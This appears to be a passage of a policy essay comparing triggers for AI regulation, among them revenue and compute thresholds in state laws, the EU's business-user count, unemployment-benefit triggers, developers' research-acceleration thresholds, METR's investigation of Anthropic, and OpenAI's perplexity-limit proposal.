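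A late measure does less harm in this role because the duties are ongoing. A company whose revenue passes $500 million in 2027 takes on the extra duties in 2028 and keeps them while its revenue stays above that threshold, regardless of which of its models turns out to be dangerous. The main developers are far above the threshold. Anthropic booked $4.59 billion in 2025, more than nine times the required amount, so disputes over gross and net revenue do not affect its status. Revenue is also fair evidence that a company can pay for lawyers and safety staff, which matters because the legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

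An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators raised it to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits in order to address opposition. Anthropic had about $390 million in revenue in 2024, so if SB 53 had applied in 2025, Anthropic would have counted as a large developer under the lower threshold but not the higher one. Anthropic voluntarily added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Another company of its size might not have done so.

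The test also misses developers with no sales. When Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, the company said it would release nothing before its first product, a safe superintelligence. A company with such a plan could spend billions of investors' dollars without earning revenue. It would still count as a frontier developer in California if it trained a large enough model, but it would owe no report until it released one, and it would not have to send the state any summaries of the risks from internal use.

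The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 could have covered such a company, because it applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Legislators later replaced this spending test with California's revenue test, and the law takes effect in January 2027. Uniform rules make compliance simpler, but the spending test was more closely tied to the danger, since a developer has to buy computing before it can build a powerful model and may never have to sell anything.

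California could still change its definition. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future, and it requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. The department must favour tests that outsiders can verify and that a developer can apply before it starts training. Computing expenditure is easier to apply in advance than revenue, because a developer knows its budget before a training run but can only guess at its sales. Revenue may be easier for outsiders to verify, at least for companies that publish audited accounts.

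A developer couldn't avoid SB 53's revenue test by splitting into several companies, because the law counts the combined revenue of companies under common control. It doesn't count the revenue of minority investors, so Amazon's investment in Anthropic doesn't add Amazon's revenue to Anthropic's.

Illinois's SB 315 attaches a heavier duty to the same $500 million threshold. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first American law to require large AI developers to hire independent auditors. The yearly compliance audits are required from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A company that passed $500 million in January 2028 would therefore qualify in January 2029 and need an auditor from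 about April, some 15 months after reaching the threshold. That delay is tolerable for a yearly check of a company's procedures but would be far too long for a warning about a particular model.

Revenue will probably matter more in these laws as more developers pass the computing threshold, because revenue determines which of them have more than the basic duties. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 calculations today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

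### The EU's count of business users

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model's market reach can help qualify it as having "systemic risk", which places extra duties on its provider. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that create this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, but the European Commission can also designate a model below that level using criteria in Annex XIII. One criterion is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which is presumed once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

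The EU has more than 30 million businesses, so 10,000 is roughly 0.03% of them. A popular product could reach that number soon after release, long before it affected productivity or employment figures. But a registered user may hardly use the model. The presumption also covers only the model's reach, so the Commission still has to decide whether its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

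Like other measures of adoption, the count works for risks that grow as more firms use a model, but it misses models that a developer uses only internally. It can also miss open models, which companies can download and run without registering with the developer. The computing threshold applies earlier, because a provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed it, which can happen before training ends.

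### Support for people who lose work

Unemployment programmes respond to economic harm, so their economic triggers should measure realised impact. The American Extended Benefits programme, created in 1970, normally gives unemployed people up to 13 more weeks of payments when their state meets two conditions. The share of insured workers claiming benefits must average at least 5% over 13 weeks, and must be at least 120% of its average for the same weeks in the previous two years.

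A state might not meet the second condition if AI displaced workers gradually. Suppose a state's rate rises from 4.6% to 5.0% and then to 5.4% over two years. The average of the two earlier figures is 4.8%, and 120% of that is 5.76%, so the extra payments don't start. If the rate kept rising by 0.4 points a year, the state would never meet the condition. Some states have adopted alternative triggers that would respond, but the standard rule works best for sudden recessions.

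The programme's measure would also leave out many of the people who may be losing most from AI. Young people who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance. If employers stop hiring juniors, as the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggests they may have, the insured unemployment rate might barely change.

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a faster trigger in 2019. Under her rule, the government would send people money when the three-month average unemployment rate rose at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. The rule identified past recessions early, but in summer 2024 the rate reached that threshold and no recession followed. A false alarm would cost the government money, though some of it would still reach people who need it.

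OpenAI proposed something similar for AI in April 2026. Its *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* suggests that temporary support, such as unemployment benefits, wage insurance or cash payments, should expand automatically when measures of displacement pass a set level, then shrink when conditions improve. The main advantage is that legislators would design the programme beforehand. A delay in unemployment data matters less if payments start within weeks of the data's release than if Congress then has to spend a year designing a programme.

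It is hard to tell which job losses AI caused. In March 2025, New York began asking employers who announced mass layoffs whether automation was a reason, and Bloomberg reported in the following months that no employer had said yes. That November, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Better reports would help researchers, but managers often have several reasons for a layoff and may prefer to give the least embarrassing one.

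A programme can avoid this problem by helping everyone who loses work, whatever the cause. An ordinary recession would then trigger payments even though AI didn't cause it, but people who lose their jobs in a recession also need help. This approach doesn't work for a safety trigger, because a regulator who tightened safeguards in every recession would usually be acting for no reason.

### How developers define an acceleration of research

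AI developers have reason to monitor their own research because AI could speed it up and so lead to more dangerous AI sooner. Their policies combine tests of ability with measures of what has already happened. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model can reach the Critical level for self-improvement in either of two ways. It can be a superhuman research scientist, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator. Or it can produce a new generation of models "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and sustain that pace for several months, which OpenAI calls a lagging indicator.

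The next table gives thresholds from the 2025 versions of three developers' policies.

| Developer and threshold | Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | An effect like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Unclear, because OpenAI could estimate the effect or observe it |
| OpenAI, Critical (first route) | A superhuman research-scientist agent | Ability |
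| OpenAI, Critical (second route) | A new generation of models in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | Realised impact |
| Google DeepMind, research uplift | AI that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially | Either |
| Google DeepMind, research autonomy | AI able to replace any Google team working on AI, at comparable cost | Ability |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Two years of average progress in one year, "observed or projected" | Realised impact or a forecast |

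Anthropic's 2025 policy set its threshold at two years' progress in one. Anthropic estimated that effective training compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so meeting the threshold would mean growth of about 1,000-fold in a year. By September 2026, Anthropic was instead testing whether AI itself had doubled the pace of progress for a sustained period.

These thresholds avoid much of the delay in revenue or productivity figures. The developer is the first user of its own models, so there is no wait for customers, and models it never sells count too. But requiring the speed-up to last creates a new delay. If research goes *s* times as fast as normal and the developer waits *T* months to confirm that the speed-up lasts, it completes *s* × *T* months of normal progress before the threshold is met. At OpenAI's fivefold speed, the developer would make 15 months of progress at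 the 2024 rate during a three-month wait. With a twofold speed-up measured over a year, it would make 24 months of normal progress.

A shorter wait would cause more false alarms, because one unusually good model can look like a lasting change. An ability test doesn't require the wait, but nobody knows how to test every skill a research team needs. A system might also double a team's speed without being able to replace any of its members.

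### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's 2026 figures let us compare AI's share of a developer's research with the effect on progress. On September 17, Anthropic announced that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Yet the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, found no sustained twofold acceleration in progress.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains how Anthropic made the index. The company examined Slack messages and other internal records, then rated the work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, or "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates with people, but none had reached AL5.

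The two findings are compatible. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74% of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to cut the time spent on the remaining work by about a third. In practice, people still spend time supervising the work that Claude leads, so that cut would have to be larger.

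The index may also overstate Claude's contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. An AI judge that reads Slack messages may miss how much of a finished task an engineer had to repair. Cheap agents could also increase the share of work that Claude leads by taking on tasks that nobody would have bothered with before, without making the next model arrive sooner.

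Bottlenecks are another possible reason for the gap. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, concluded from this that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if each line of code was worth as much as before. For example, if output is the geometric mean of code and other work, then producing eight times as much code with the same amount of other work multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8.

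Colleagues at METR disagreed with him, and commenters on Kwa's post raised the bottleneck objection. If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and each used to take half the time, code that took no time to write could at most double the output of both. If the amount of code rose eightfold, most of the extra code would add nothing to research. One commenter said that coding agents let his team test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before. Even doubling researchers' output might not double progress, because experiments also require chips.

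A third possibility is that progress had accelerated but Anthropic couldn't yet confirm it. The strongest evidence for this came seven weeks after the index.

### METR's investigation

On November 5, 2026, METR published an investigation of Anthropic's research based on 11 weeks of access to internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and thought AI probably accounted for most of it by October 2026.

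In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. He also reports that the Opus 5.5 system card had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Anthropic had found that it was below the threshold, and the two assessments came within about six weeks of each other.

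Part of the difference comes from attribution, because the pace of progress can double without meeting a threshold that counts only AI's contribution. Suppose the pace is 1.9 times the earlier one and AI is responsible for 60% of the increase, which would fit METR's "majority". AI alone has then raised the pace to 1 + 0.6 × 0.9, or about 1.5 times the earlier one. At that 60% share, the total would have to reach about 2.7 times for AI alone to double the pace.

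The measured speed-up also depends on the baseline period. METR compared recent progress with March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's 2025 policy used the average for 2018 to 2024. Epoch AI's index had already been rising nearly twice as fast since 2024 as before. If Anthropic's models followed that trend, another 1.9-fold speed-up would make progress about 3.6 times as fast as before 2024. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes the acceleration it found to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. People developed that technique, so most of the earlier speed-up probably shouldn't count as AI accelerating research.

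Some of the evidence was also too new for the September system card. METR's data included three unreleased models, and Anthropic finished training the last of them in September or October. Mowshowitz writes that including recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from the roughly 1.7 times given in another Anthropic system card to 1.9 times. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Release decisions can therefore hide an acceleration of research from outsiders, just as they keep capability from showing up in revenue figures.

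METR's result could be too high. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and not extend to messier work. Anthropic might also have underestimated its earlier models, which would make recent progress look faster. Staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR's own experiment with programmers showed that such impressions are unreliable. If the staff were right and progress only doubled, something other than their time must have been limiting progress.

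A real acceleration seems to have been under way by September, with the index as an early sign of it. It is still uncertain whether AI's share of the acceleration has passed a factor of two, because the plausible range extends above and below two. A trigger that depends on the difference between 1.5 and 2 will produce disputes like this one even when everyone is honest.

Anthropic also has a large influence on the result, because it produces the index, surveys its own staff and decides whether it has crossed its own threshold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too few respondents and imprecise questions. METR also said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating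 it.

The November investigation was more independent, but Anthropic chose what METR could publish. METR's report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show competitors how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, and it means a government would need its own access to the data. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

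It is less clear what Anthropic would have to do after crossing the threshold. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the 2026 policy as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, and argues that it contains no real commitments. If he is right, the threshold is useful as a reason to publish evidence, but it isn't a trigger, because nobody has to act when Anthropic reaches it.

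### Perplexity as a limit on development

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Measuring it requires neither customers nor a record of past research speed. He would measure it on the base model, which is the model after the first and largest stage of training, before the developer teaches it to follow instructions or reason at length.

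A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gives the correct tokens probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A lower number means better predictions. OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase that it had excluded from their training data. The percentages in the table are the geometric mean of the probabilities, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

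| Log-perplexity | Probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | New results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further powerful capabilities, not yet known |

Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example with a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not propose a first limit or a date.

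The proposal would give much earlier warning than an economic trigger. A developer can measure perplexity during training and can often forecast it before training starts, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 by extrapolating from much smaller models. Perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a fixed limit on compute misses. A limit on the level of perplexity needs only one measurement, so developers wouldn't have to agree on how fast research used to go or how much of the speed-up came from AI.

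But perplexity doesn't measure danger. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score, so the first limit would have to be a guess. He also lists technical problems with the measure: developers use different test data, the lowest possible score is unknown, and reasoning at length makes a model far more capable without changing its base model's perplexity.

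The omission of reasoning is serious. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over that period, METR's time horizon grew from a few minutes to several hours. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. A developer could also deliberately avoid the limit by shifting effort to later stages of training. Pachocki's phrase "perplexity and other measurements" leaves room for a second test, but he doesn't specify one.

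Comparing models from different companies is difficult but possible. Microsoft measured its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test data and reported a score of 0.819, which could be compared directly with OpenAI's scores because both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. For companies that divide text differently, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggested measuring how well a model predicts each byte of text, since the size of a byte doesn't depend on the model. An inspector would also need to keep the test data secret so that developers couldn't train on the answers.

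According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the principles for legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people. Enforcing the limit would require measuring the speed of progress inside each company. METR needed 11 weeks to do that at one company that cooperated, and its estimate still ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

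### The American definition of "super intelligence"

The US government is also preparing a definition that could affect future triggers. In an executive order signed on September 29, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and gave his science adviser until November 28 to propose a legal definition of the new term. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that only Congress can change the definition in existing law, and that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public.

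Until Congress acts, the term has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in existing federal law. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* reports that this covers any machine-based system that works towards objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a physical or virtual environment. This definition contains no economic terms and sets no minimum level of ability. Under the order, the science adviser is to consider whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the old one. He could add a test of valuable work, but the order does not call for one.

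The current definition suits a law meant to cover every kind of AI, but it would be useless as a safety trigger because an email spam filter meets it.
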